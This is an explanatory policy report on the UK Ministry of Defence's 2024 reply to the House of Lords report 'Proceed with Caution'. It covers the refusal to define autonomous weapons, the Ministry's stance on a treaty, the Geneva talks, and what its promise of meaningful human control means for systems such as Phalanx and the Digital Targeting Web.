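# The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 reply to the Lords report "Proceed with Caution" on AI in weapons

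## The Lords report and the government's reply

On 1 December 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, published *Proceed with Caution: Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems*. It contained 36 conclusions and recommendations on how Britain should develop, buy and use weapons that rely on AI. The Ministry of Defence replied for the government in February 2024 with *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords*, a 22-page paper numbered CP 1023. The Ministry accepted much of what the committee asked for and said it was already doing a good deal of it. But it declined to define an autonomous weapon, did not commit to a new treaty, and did not rule out AI in the systems that control Britain's nuclear weapons.

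### The committee and its inquiry

The AI in Weapon Systems Committee was a special inquiry committee. The Lords appoints these to examine one current question and finish within a year, alongside its permanent committees on broad subjects, as UK Parliament explains in *Select Committees*. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, had suggested the committee, and the House set it up on 31 January 2023 with Lord Lisvane, who belongs to no party, as chair. Its members included Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary; Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former chief of the defence staff; and Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a former defence minister. Its specialist advisers were Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow and Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute.

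The committee began hearings in March 2023. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that gave evidence, counted 35 witnesses questioned in person and nearly 70 written submissions. Members also visited Cambridge and Scotland. According to Hansard (2024), the official record of debates, Lord Houghton later told the House that the technical evidence was "extremely diverse in its views on risk and timescale".

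Drone Wars UK complained that the committee's members came "entirely from the core of the UK's political and military establishment", and thought such a group was never likely to oppose new weapons in principle. That is probably right, but the members' backgrounds also made it hard for the Ministry to dismiss their criticisms as hostility towards the armed forces.

### Terms and existing policy

An autonomous weapon system is, roughly, a weapon that can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. Some weapons in service already come close, such as Phalanx, a close-range defence on Royal Navy ships that a crew can operate by hand or leave to identify and fire on incoming threats by itself. Lord Hamilton recalled that when the committee asked campaigners against "killer robots" about Phalanx, they said their case did not apply to it. People may therefore use the same term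 for quite different machines.

The Ministry treats autonomy as a matter of degree. In its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) it set out a spectrum of five steps:

1. Human operated: a person does the work.
2. Operator assistance: the system helps the person.
3. Task autonomy: the operator starts a pre-set task and the system carries it out independently.
4. Conditional autonomy: the operator chooses an action, and the system performs it under supervision and in specified conditions.
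5. Highly autonomous: the system makes its own decisions within goals that people have set.

The spectrum covers military systems from logistics to weapons and marks no point beyond which a weapon becomes unacceptable. According to the Ministry, the right amount of human oversight depends on the system's design, its mission and the setting in which forces use it. The committee reproduced the spectrum in its summary, so both sides accepted that autonomy comes in degrees.

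International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to weapons with any degree of autonomy. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Ministry's main policy statement on military AI, lists four core principles of this law. Distinction requires an attacker to tell fighters from civilians. Necessity limits force to what a legitimate military purpose requires, and humanity rules out suffering that serves no such purpose. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. States must also check whether the law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Lawyers call this an Article 36 review, after an article in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

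Governments have argued for years over whether autonomous weapons need their own rules. Their main forum is the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets in Geneva under a UN treaty on certain conventional weapons. The Ministry regards the group as the right place for negotiations, but the Lords committee complained that its previous twelve months of discussion had produced nothing of substance.

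*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* also contains five ethical principles, which the Ministry applies to all its AI, from office software to weapons:

- Human-centricity: the Ministry must weigh a system's effects on people, including the people it targets.
- Responsibility: identifiable humans must answer for what a system does, and the means by which they control it must be clear.
- Understanding: those who work with a system must know enough about how it behaves and where it fails.
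- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible must look for unintended harm and reduce it.
- Reliability: a system must be demonstrably robust and secure.

The principles add to the Ministry's legal duties without changing them. They also leave a lot to judgement. The Ministry acknowledges, for instance, that "appropriately understood" means something different for a mechanic than for a commander. In *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the Ministry still presented the principles as the basis of its policy.

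### The four headline proposals

The committee did not object to the slogan "ambitious, safe, responsible", but complained that the Ministry's aspiration had "not lived up to reality". It proposed four main remedies, which Parliament summarised on publication day in *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*.

The committee wanted Britain to lead international work on rules for autonomous weapons. These could be a binding treaty or non-binding measures that clarify existing law; the committee cared more about speed and effect than about form. As part of this work, it wanted Britain to press for a ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the sensors, networks, procedures and people that a state uses to detect an attack and to decide on, order and carry out the use of nuclear weapons.

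The committee was surprised to find that Britain had no operational definition of autonomous weapons. It wanted the government to adopt one for making and explaining policy, which ministers could revise as the technology changed.

The Lords committee wanted human control at every stage of a weapon's life, from design to deployment, so that a human would remain the moral agent behind an attack and the attack would comply with the law.

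Lastly, the committee wanted the Ministry to reform procurement. Witnesses had said that the procurement system was overly bureaucratic, lacked accountability, and lacked capability in software and data, on which AI depends. The committee thought revolutionary change might be necessary and warned that "time is short".

Unlike the report, the committee's online summary, *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), lists the nuclear ban as a separate proposal and omits procurement. The committee wanted to prohibit only systems that could not meet the requirements of humanitarian law, and it did not ask Britain to give up autonomous weapons altogether in either version.

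### What the reply was, and how it was organised

The government normally responds in writing to select committee reports. It has undertaken to do so within two months where possible, though the Institute for Government notes in *Select committees* that it often takes longer. This reply came about two and a half weeks late. The government gave it some weight by publishing it as a command paper, a document that a minister formally presents to Parliament. The Cabinet Office's guidance to civil servants, *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), reserves that form for replies "on matters of substance".

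The reply was not binding. A committee cannot compel the government to accept a recommendation, and promises in a response are statements of policy that ministers can later change or drop. The committee would not be there to check whether the government kept its promises, because temporary Lords committees normally dissolve once they have reported. Its former members had to wait for a debate in the full House in April 2024 to give their assessment of the reply.

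The Ministry answered the committee's 36 points by theme rather than in their original order, using four sections: general principles (6 points); ethics, law and governance (13); safeguarding against risks (6); and "enablers" such as skills, data and procurement (11). About a third of the points are findings, and the rest are requests for government action. The Ministry often gave a single answer to several related points, so it is hard to count exactly how many it accepted or refused.

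The Ministry most often agreed with the committee, usually adding that work had already begun. For example, the committee asked how the government planned to become a leader in responsible standards for every stage of a weapon's life. The Ministry "entirely" agreed that it should set out such plans and pointed to a forthcoming internal rulebook, *Dependable AI in Defence*, which it published later in 2024.

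The Ministry accepted some recommendations with reservations. The committee wanted operators to have enough technical knowledge to understand a weapon's limits and to override it when necessary. The Ministry agreed, with the "slight qualification" that an operator is unlikely to need a software engineer's knowledge and that what counts as sufficient will depend on the system. This is sensible, but it means that the Ministry will decide how much knowledge is enough for each system.

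The Ministry explicitly disagreed with the report only about adopting a definition, which it did not intend to do "at this time".

The committee had asked Britain to lead efforts towards a ban on AI in nuclear command. The Ministry neither accepted nor rejected this recommendation, and its reply did not mention a ban. It promised instead that humans would keep political control of the weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems".

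Drone Wars UK wrote in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) that the Ministry welcomed whatever suited its existing plans and rejected whatever challenged them. The answers on the definition and on nuclear command support this. But the Ministry conceded that it had "more to do" on its panel of outside ethics advisers, whose secrecy the committee had criticised, and promised to publish the panel's minutes.

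On practical matters, the Ministry described many activities but made few commitments that an outsider could measure. The committee had found that the Ministry offered AI specialists about half of what companies paid, and suggested new pay scales or secondments from industry. The Ministry admitted that it might not be able to compete on pay, and offered more flexible allowances, exchanges with industry, a new official to lead on AI skills, and the appeal of work that serves the country. Drone Wars UK called this "little more than flannel", but granted that the Ministry has little power over government pay. On data, the Ministry said that it was writing its ownership of defence data into contracts, pursuing data-sharing with allies, and would "examine options" for making suppliers disclose how they had trained their models. It did not take up the committee's suggestion that independent bodies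 should certify datasets. The committee had also proposed that an independent group of experienced executives overhaul the buying of AI. The Ministry replied that it had created a unit called Commercial X to speed up purchasing, and would consider adding outside expertise, potentially through an independent body. On the risk that terrorists or criminals might build autonomous weapons from commercial drones, it referred the committee to existing export controls and the Home Office's counter-drone unit, which helps police forces to detect, track and identify drones. Progress on the wider reforms seems to have been slow. A later committee report published by the UK Parliament, written during the next government's reassessment of the armed forces (the Strategic Defence Review), still found a gap between the Ministry's rhetoric on AI and the reality.

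### The Ministry's general case

The Ministry's separate answers rested on a broader argument, which it made most fully where it refused the definition. Its priority was "to maximise our military capability in the face of growing threats", and it cited Russia's war in Ukraine. It saw no gap in the law that would justify holding back, because the conduct that worried the committee was "already prohibited under existing legal mechanisms". It also thought new restrictions might do harm, because it expected adversaries to use international pressure and legal instruments to delay legitimate research in countries like Britain while continuing unsafe projects of their own.

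The point about adversaries is less decisive than it looks. A government that would cheat on a new treaty can also break existing law, yet the Ministry does not conclude that Britain should loosen its present obligations. For the argument to work, the Ministry has to show that new rules would prohibit something that existing law permits and that Britain has good reason to want. It did try to show this, but its case depends on what a definition would cover.

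The Ministry ended its reply by saying that the report's title, "Proceed with caution", "mirrors the MOD's approach to AI adoption". The committee did support proceeding. It believed that AI could bring real military benefits and might reduce casualties, and it had asked for enough research money to find out. The Ministry's claim to be cautious is harder to accept, because the committee had spent ten months looking at how the Ministry put its cautious principles into practice and had concluded that the practice fell short.

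## Why the Ministry would not define autonomous weapons

The committee thought that Britain, without an operational definition, would struggle to make meaningful policy on autonomous weapons or take a full part in international talks about them. Other states and organisations had adopted flexible definitions that did not depend on a particular technology, and the committee saw "no good reason" why Britain could not do the same. It drafted two definitions and asked the government to adopt them "without further delay". The Ministry of Defence reprinted them in its reply before turning them down:

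- "Fully" autonomous weapon systems are systems that, "once activated, can identify, select, and engage targets with lethal force", and can do so "without further intervention by an operator".
- "Partially" autonomous weapon systems are systems with "varying degrees of decision-making autonomy" in their critical functions. The committee's examples of these functions were identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging a target.

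The wording for "fully" autonomous weapons depends on what a system can do, regardless of how its crew uses it. The wording for "partially" autonomous weapons sets no minimum level of autonomy. Missiles that home in on radar signals, which armed forces have used since the 1980s, arguably have some autonomy in interception. Such breadth would do little harm in a working definition for officials, but a treaty banning everything it covered would prohibit much of what a modern navy relies on.

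### From "higher-level intent" to no definition

Britain used to have a definition. In a 2017 doctrine publication on unmanned aircraft, the Ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent", meaning they could grasp what a commander was trying to achieve and work out how to do it themselves. A weapon that only searched for targets matching its programming and then fired did not qualify. Under this definition, Britain could deny having autonomous weapons even where other governments would have used the word.

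In 2018 an earlier Lords committee, on artificial intelligence in general, asked the government to align its definition of autonomous weapons with the rest of the world's. According to Army Technology, a defence news site, the committee warned that Britain could otherwise find itself "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory". By 2023 the Ministry had dropped the old definition without replacing it.

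The Ministry told the 2023 inquiry that such terms had "acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation". It also feared that an overly narrow definition would soon go out of date and hinder international discussions. Lord Lisvane quoted this evidence when the House of Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024. He was not convinced and thought a lasting definition was possible.

The Ministry's witnesses had been less firm in person. In the AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) from 7 September, James Cartlidge, then minister for defence procurement, said that the problem was less the difficulty of defining the weapons than the "unintended consequences" of a very rigid definition. Paul Lincoln, one of the Ministry's most senior civil servants, said that a definition was "not necessarily a bad thing" if it was not too constraining, because it would help the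 conversation. When Lord Clement-Jones asked about NATO's definition of "autonomous", Cartlidge answered "Pass". He had a copy by the end of the session, but it was long, so he offered to send it by letter.

The committee proposed roughly what Lincoln had described, a working definition that ministers could revise. By February 2024, however, the Ministry was worried about adopting any definition, and no longer argued that one would go out of date.

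### The four claims in the reply

The Ministry now rested its refusal on four claims. Two came from its general case: existing law was already sufficient, and adversaries would exploit new rules. The other two concerned definitions themselves:

- People in the international debate tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons. The Ministry accepted that the committee did not intend this.
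- The proposed definitions classify a weapon by its potential and ignore the controls that people place on it. A ban could therefore catch a system that never acts autonomously in practice.

Only the claim about a treaty ban counts against every definition, however worded. It has some basis. In the AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) from the opening hearing in March, Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, described starting with a broad baseline definition and then building new rules on it. But she wanted to ban only two groups of weapons covered by that definition, those whose effects users cannot adequately predict or control and those that target people. Militaries could keep the rest, subject to limits on where, when and against what they used them. The United States has also had an official definition for years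 without accepting a ban.

The objection about a system's potential applies only to the committee's wording, and Cartlidge had already hinted at an alternative. He told the AI in Weapons Systems Committee that outcomes depend on "the configuration of the system as a whole", rather than on the most autonomous behaviour it might be capable of. The Ministry could have proposed a similar definition that counted a weapon as autonomous when its users had set it to choose and attack its own targets. But outsiders cannot easily see how a weapon is set. Hinds pointed out that some drones in current wars can fly either under remote control or autonomously, and that nobody outside knows which mode their users choose. A definition based on use would therefore work better for Britain's own policy than for a treaty whose members had to check on each other.

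The committee wanted a definition for making policy and talking to other governments. The claim that existing law covers everything is hardly an answer to that request, because it implies only that nobody needs a definition to decide what is lawful. The claim about adversaries concerns binding rules, so it is a reason against a definition only if definitions lead to treaties.

### Phalanx and the meaning of "fully autonomous"

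Cartlidge himself raised the example of Phalanx, the navy's close-range defensive gun, which shows how much depends on the choice of words. A commanding officer decides that a threat justifies switching the gun on, and it then engages incoming targets within limits that people have programmed. Cartlidge said this human involvement means the gun is not fully autonomous, as it would be if it "could just choose to come on and engage". Lincoln's test for a fully autonomous weapon was that no human would be accountable for what it did.

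The various definitions give different results for the same gun:

| Definition | What makes a weapon autonomous | Phalanx in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's earlier doctrine | It understands higher-level intent | Not autonomous |
| United States | Once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention | Autonomous, with human supervision |
| Red Cross | It selects and applies force to targets without human intervention | Autonomous |
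| The committee, for "fully" autonomous | Once activated, it can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force, without an operator | Fully autonomous, if shooting down a missile counts as lethal force |
| The Ministry's witnesses in 2023, for "fully" autonomous | No human is involved or accountable, from design to use | Not fully autonomous |

The committee's definition of "fully" autonomous weapons is close to the American definition of autonomous weapons in general, which includes weapons a human supervises and can override. By adding "fully", the committee arguably put a lawful and useful naval gun in the class of weapon that ministers had promised never to own. The Ministry had good reason to object, but it could have just asked the committee to drop the word "fully".

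Campaigners did not want to ban Phalanx, whichever of these descriptions was used. In the AI in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) from 8 June, the roboticist Noel Sharkey placed it in a separate class of weapons that "sense and react to military objects". Richard Moyes, who coordinates the Stop Killer Robots campaign, thought missile defences fit the general description of autonomous weapons but that their users had enough control over them. Sharkey worried about a small extension of the same technology. A German gun called MANTIS shoots down mortar shells, and its manufacturer says it can also locate the mortar that fired them. If it then fired back by itself, it might hit a village without anyone checking for civilians.

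Lord Minto, the defence minister who answered the April debate, repeated that Britain does not possess fully autonomous weapons and has "no intention of developing them". On the Ministry's test this rules out very little, because somebody always designs, programs and releases a weapon. To find the limit, Lord Fairfax asked Cartlidge and Lincoln about a case in which a person releases a swarm of defensive drones that then decide for themselves how to fight an attacking swarm. Cartlidge called the case hypothetical but thought it arguably acceptable if people had set tight parameters for the drones, and Lincoln also pointed to the limits set in their design. Cartlidge also said that most countries would regard fully autonomous weapons as inherently unlawful. If so, the promise not to have them adds little to the promise to obey the law.

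Noam Lubell, a law professor at the University of Essex, told the AI in Weapons Systems Committee that Britain and the United States had at times described the same systems in opposite ways, one saying that it used them under human supervision and the other that it did not have them and never would. Clement-Jones said in the Lords that the lack of a definition lets the government deny having such systems.

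### The case for and against any definition

Lord Browne gave the fullest criticism in the April debate. He accepted that the questions were complex, but thought that in making good policy "complexity should not be a refuge but a rebuke". The committee had asked only for a provisional definition to show the government's current thinking, which people otherwise had to guess. The Ministry was understood to be using NATO's definition of "autonomous", but this left words such as "goals" and "parameters" undefined. Browne also cited two of the inquiry's expert witnesses. Stuart Russell had said that vagueness was damaging cooperation between governments, and Mariarosaria Taddeo feared that it let unscrupulous states develop autonomous weapons without calling them that.

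Lord Holmes, a Conservative, asked the government to reopen the question of a definition because any strategy would depend on it. Baroness Anderson, speaking for Labour, then in opposition, had some sympathy with the Ministry's legal worries. But she thought the lack of a definition must make it harder to talk to allies and industry, and suggested an "agreed framework" as an alternative. Minto did not respond to that suggestion. He answered that humanitarian law already governs these weapons, so defining them "will not strengthen their lawful use", and that the main safeguard is human involvement throughout a weapon's life. His answer again addressed legality rather than the practical uses his critics had in mind.

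Lord Attlee, a Conservative peer who supported the Ministry, was "relaxed" about the refusal because a definition might exclude unforeseen developments. In March, Lubell had made a more thorough case against a definition. Most definitions cover weapons that have been in service for decades, and they stress autonomy when the problem may be AI. A landmine is autonomous but unintelligent, whereas an AI system under supervision can raise all the problems that worry people. Autonomy also often belongs to one function of a weapon rather than the whole, and the field changes quickly. Lubell preferred principles and rules that apply to any system, whatever it is called.

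His colleague on the panel, Daragh Murray of Queen Mary University of London, gave the example of an AI system that picks out a target from intelligence data and passes it to the human pilot of an ordinary fighter jet. The jet is not an autonomous weapon, but the pilot may still bomb the wrong building if the AI system was wrong. This seems to me the best reason not to rely on a definition alone.

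It is a weaker reason for having no definition, since a government can define a class of weapons for some purposes and still apply general principles to everything else. Lubell himself said that anyone drafting a treaty on a particular category of weapons "absolutely" has to define it.

### The refusal of a new treaty

The committee had also called for "swift agreement of an effective international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. It wanted governments to agree on the criteria a weapon must meet to comply with humanitarian law. In its written reply, the Ministry of Defence did not directly say whether it accepted the call. It described existing law as an "effective, proven and technology-agnostic framework" and listed Britain's diplomatic work. In April, Minto said more bluntly that the government did not support the call because such an agreement "would be a gift to our adversaries".

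Lubell largely shared the Ministry's view of the law. He argued that a state that asks for new rules implies that the present ones have a gap, which others could exploit during the years it takes to agree a treaty. He also expected a treaty to be as general as the existing rules, so lawyers would still have to work out what it meant for each system. Hinds agreed that existing law applies to autonomous weapons and already forbids some of them. But she wanted specific rules because states had spent nearly ten years in Geneva disagreeing about what limits the existing law implies.

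They differed most clearly over weapons that target people. Lubell noted that most current systems cannot tell a child with a toy gun from a short soldier with a real one, so using them to target people would already be unlawful. He regarded this as a technological problem that might eventually be solved. Hinds would still want a ban if it were, because she objects on ethical grounds to removing human agency from a decision to kill. Moyes agreed, and pointed to sentry guns on the Korean border that could target people autonomously, though their users do not operate them in that mode. A future weapon that reliably identified enemy soldiers might therefore be lawful even though many people would want to ban it. The Ministry does not address this case when it claims that the law already prohibits the unethical outcomes.

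The committee, however, asked for a ban only on weapons that cannot comply with existing law. If such weapons are already illegal, as the Ministry maintains, a treaty against them would not deprive Britain of any weapon it may lawfully use. The Ministry's real fear must be that negotiations would extend the ban to weapons that are now lawful.

In March 2023 Britain co-sponsored a proposal for international rules in Geneva, "Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems", which included an article on preventing weapons that by their nature nobody could use lawfully. Cartlidge told the AI in Weapons Systems Committee that a joint submission with the United States that year, apparently the same document, had referred to the American definition, which he called "helpful". So Britain was willing to use a definition in a proposal for international rules less than a year before it told the committee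 that definitions threatened its defence interests. A paper that proposes rules seems at least as likely to become the starting point for a treaty as a working definition in a British policy document, though the Ministry could reply that citing an ally's definition is different from adopting one.

Several peers doubted that a treaty was achievable. Lord Hamilton had signed the committee's report but told the House of Lords he was certain that "nothing whatever is going to happen on this front". Attlee pointed to the war in Ukraine, where each side jams the radio links to the other's drones. He said that an army fighting for survival would have to use any drones it had that could find and attack targets without a link, unless a treaty prevented it. Lord Stevens preferred a non-binding 2023 political declaration on military AI, which more than 50 countries had endorsed, though not Russia or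 China. Lisvane had anticipated these doubts in his opening speech, arguing that reports of AI targeting in Gaza made agreement urgent and that a government that wanted to lead on responsible AI should press for it. Clement-Jones asked how new law would threaten Britain's defence interests, and whether ministers would back the UN Secretary-General's call for a binding treaty by 2026. Minto promised to answer his questions in writing.

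### Geneva and New York since the reply

In late 2023 Britain and other states asked the Geneva expert group to "formulate a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. The group's working drafts of 2024 and 2025 described a lethal autonomous weapon, in essence, as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This is close to the wording the Ministry had refused. On 5 September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The forum works by consensus, so Britain at least did not block it.

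States met again in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to discuss the possible basis of a future instrument (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*). Nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a legally binding ban. After talks that ran overnight, the 128 participating states agreed only to start drafting an instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Opposition from the United States and Russia had weakened the deal. It left open whether any future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal treaty negotiations and that the talks will continue until 2028.

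The Ministry was right that an agreed definition would lead to work on an instrument. Its prediction that a treaty would help adversaries looks less accurate, because Russia would have little reason to block a treaty that helped it. Russia may just dislike being seen to break rules, but that would suggest that rules put some pressure on it. Britain's refusal to adopt its own definition did not stop other states from agreeing on one.

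No single state can block a vote at the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions are not binding. Britain supported its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. A further resolution won 163 votes in October 2026, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by the campaign Stop Killer Robots.

Labour has governed since July 2024 and does not appear to have reversed the refusal. In October 2026 an MP asked how Britain was working with other countries to regulate military AI. The Foreign Office's answer of 20 October, in UK Parliament's *Armed Conflict* (2026), lists a UN resolution on military AI that Britain co-sponsored, a series of international meetings on its responsible use, and work with NATO. It does not mention a definition of autonomous weapons, a treaty on them, or the agreed framework that Anderson had suggested while in opposition.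 A short answer is weak evidence, but a minister with a new policy on any of these would have had good reason to mention it.

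## What the Ministry promised on human control, including over nuclear weapons

The Ministry refused to say which weapons count as autonomous and based its case on how people would control them. It promised "meaningful human control", which means enough human judgement over a weapon and its effects for people to remain responsible for them. It said it would provide this through "context-appropriate human involvement", its term for human judgement whose type and timing vary with the system, the threat and the surroundings. Lord Minto told the House of Lords in April 2024 that the Ministry would always have such involvement "and, therefore, meaningful human control, responsibility and accountability".

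The Ministry decides how much human involvement suits each context. If that "therefore" means any suitable amount counts as meaningful control, the Ministry keeps its promise whenever it follows its own judgement.

### How involvement becomes control

In its reply, the Ministry of Defence counted as involvement any point at which "authorised, suitably qualified and experienced people exercise judgement" to direct or limit what a system does. It grouped these points by when they occur:

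- Before use, people write policy, manage risks, test the system and train its operators.
- During use, they follow targeting procedures, set the system's parameters, monitor how it performs and coordinate it with other forces in the area.
- After use, they report what happened, investigate, and update the system.

The Ministry said the controls would vary from one system to another and left open which ones it would use, but it called the requirement for a lawful and ethical effect "immutable".

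These activities give people very different amounts of power over a particular attack. An investigation may prevent later mistakes, but it happens too late to stop the one under investigation. Testing shows a commander how a weapon tends to behave, but not what it is about to hit. The Ministry called this a "layered approach", which makes sense because a test can catch a fault that an operator with seconds to decide would miss. But more layers before and after an attack do not guarantee that anyone exercises judgement during it.

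The committee also wanted meaningful human control to make clear who was accountable for an attack. The Ministry "entirely" agreed that accountability cannot pass to a machine. It would assign responsibility much as it does for other weapons, through people with named safety duties, the chain of command and the rules of engagement.

That settles who is responsible for an attack, but the Ministry can name a responsible officer even for a weapon that the officer has no means of stopping. It also noted that people far from the battlefield make some of the relevant decisions, in other parts of the Ministry and outside it. This is realistic, but the more people contribute to a decision, the harder it may be to hold any of them to account. Baroness Anderson asked in the House of Lords what new processes would ensure accountability if some weapons became fully autonomous, which she thought increasingly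 likely. Minto named no new processes, but said that trained and experienced people would plan and control every defence activity with an AI component.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

Human control over an attack could mean at least three things:

- **Approval:** a person considers each target and decides whether to fire. This is the usual meaning of a human "in the loop".
- **Supervision:** the weapon chooses targets and fires, but a person watches and can stop it. Specialists often call this a human "on the loop".
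- **Advance limits:** people decide beforehand what the weapon may attack, where and for how long, and nobody intervenes after that.

The Ministry of Defence did not promise human approval, or even human supervision, in every case. It gave one example, saying that an engagement at sea or a high-speed air defence system "might warrant a greater degree of autonomous functioning" than a complex urban environment.

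Air defence is the easy case for human control. Automatic air defences can identify and respond to a threat faster than a human operator, and armed forces have used them for more than 20 years, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office. If someone had to approve each shot, the missile might hit before the system fired. A crew can instead set the gun's limits in advance, switch it on and supervise it, ready to switch it off. Hardly anyone in the British debate wanted more human control than that.

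The Ministry did not explain why engagements at sea belong in the same group. Presumably it is because open water has fewer civilians, but a busy shipping lane has plenty, so a location at sea is weak evidence by itself that few civilians are present. The Ministry's own list of relevant factors included the physical environment and the risks of the system's behaviour, and a careful commander would treat a shipping lane differently from open water.

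Limits set in advance are a weak protection in a city, where fighters and civilians mix and a building that was empty when the weapon was launched may be full when it arrives. *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI*, by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, similarly argues that a system that finds tanks on an open plain during an exercise may do much worse in the urban areas where most conflicts take place. The Ministry accepted that cities call for less autonomy than air defence does. But it did not say that a person must approve each attack there, and a weapon can be less autonomous than Phalanx and still choose some of its own targets.

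Earl Attlee gave the House of Lords a harder example. An officer controlling a drone has read an intelligence summary suggesting that enemy units are losing cohesion. The drone finds an armoured battalion group whose vehicles are parked close together in the open without camouflage, while the soldiers sit around campfires a few hundred metres away. A competent officer would see that the unit has given up and would not attack, partly because of humanitarian law, but a drone using AI might detect only a large number of enemy vehicles.

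Approval would probably prevent this attack if the officer had a clear picture and time to look at it. Supervision might also prevent it if the radio link held. Advance limits would work only if someone had thought of the right ones, such as allowing the drone to attack only vehicles that were moving or firing. An instruction to attack armoured vehicles in a certain area would let the drone destroy the unit while staying within its limits.

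The Ministry could answer that such an attack would break its promise, because the effect would be unlawful. That may be true, but it helps only if someone recognises the problem in time. Attlee himself said that under British policy the officer "controls the final decision" to engage any target. The written reply did not go that far. Lord Clement-Jones thought Attlee had in a sense argued against himself by going on to defend fully autonomous drones as a necessity in Ukraine.

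The committee had said that human control was "particularly important for the selection and attacking of targets". The Ministry replied by describing human involvement across the whole life of a system, without specifically addressing that statement. The committee had made this easier, though, by asking for control at every stage. It had also admitted that setting a minimum level of human involvement was difficult, because so much depends on the operator's training, how transparent the system is, and when, where and for how long forces use it. It never asked for a person to approve every attack. Lord Lisvane listed the Ministry's commitment to meaningful human control first among the parts of the reply that he welcomed.

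Human approval doesn't guarantee good judgement either, since someone who approves whatever the screen recommends is formally in the loop but contributes little. Baroness Hodgson cited reports that in Gaza, people spent about 20 seconds considering each target suggested by an Israeli AI system called Lavender. The Bishop of Newcastle quoted an intelligence officer as saying, "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier". In Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, an academic argues that AI becomes part of how people think about a target, which makes it much harder to control than a fleet of tanks.

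### The Digital Targeting Web

The Ministry is now building the Digital Targeting Web, which will depend heavily on what the promise of human control means. The web will connect sensors that find targets, "deciders" who choose a response, and "effectors", such as weapons, that carry it out. The government announced £1 billion for it in 2025, with the first elements due in 2026 and the web itself in 2027.

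POST describes the web as a way to support human operators' decisions, and gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a Royal Navy ship detects drones heading for a British base and shoots down some of them. The ship's data passes automatically to a headquarters, where people confirm the threat and order a jet to destroy the rest. In the second, a radar detects a suspected tank, a drone confirms its position and the system matches the target with the best weapon nearby. This example ends before anyone decides whether to fire.

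The Ministry's guidance to suppliers is not much clearer. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) lists "Assume automation; prove trust" as a guiding principle and says suppliers should design for operations at machine speed. It also requires humans to remain in the loop, but "augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this means that humans assist and the AI decides. That could be bad drafting, because in the accompanying scenario human operators check the AI's outputs and make sure they comply with the rules of engagement.

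In March 2026 the Ministry's targeting organisation presented slides to industry that included the principle "automation by default, human by exception". *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026), a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, cites the slides. The principle need not mean that weapons will fire without permission. Targeting involves a lot of routine work, such as moving data between headquarters or finding a drone that is free to take a closer look, and nobody's life depends on a person doing all of it by hand. But the principle as quoted does not separate these tasks from the decision to attack, and it makes human involvement the exception after the Ministry had told Parliament that humans would always be involved.

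Tollast and colleagues found that the people who will use the web often lack a common understanding of how it will change their roles. They also describe how the technology could let a satellite detect a target and a drone investigate it, then instantly send the coordinates to an artillery unit, with "no human involvement in the kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Under the Ministry's approach, this could still count as controlled if people had set tight enough limits beforehand.

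Another principle on the slides was that legal, ethical and security checks "must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". The RUSI paper argues that checks add steps to a process and so cannot speed it up, just as friction cannot speed up a moving object. This slightly overstates the case, because lawyers can settle some questions in advance, such as which hospitals are off limits, and software can then apply the answers instantly. The guidance to suppliers asks for "policy-as-code", which seems to mean something like this. Such a check might well be quicker than phoning a lawyer. It would be less useful for Attlee's soldiers around their campfires, because nobody could have listed them in advance.

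Speed also affects how well human approval works as a check. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day, or about one every 29 seconds. A large staff could share the work, and identifying a target is not the same as attacking it, but at that rate approval could quickly become a formality. They expect that in a major war, mid-level or even junior commanders would have to make most strike decisions, because ministers and senior officers could not follow hundreds of attacks a day. People would still be in control, but they would be more junior than those who have overseen sensitive strikes in recent decades.

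Some of the pressure to go further has come from ministers. In May 2026 Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but that Britain must be able to "take the human out of the loop when required", because its adversaries would not care about having one. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, some officials wanted to make human involvement in choosing targets optional. Carns insisted his views were consistent with existing policy.

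In 2024 Britain told the UN that it had no fully autonomous weapons, by which it meant weapons that work without "context-appropriate human involvement" or for which no human is responsible and accountable. The Ministry could say that a drone that picks its own targets falls outside this description if people have set its limits and an officer answers for it. Jessica Dorsey, an international law scholar at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly bans removing humans from targeting decisions, and that removing them could put significant pressure on the legal rules about responsibility and civilian protection. The government had already begun reviewing its regulations for uncrewed and autonomous systems that February.

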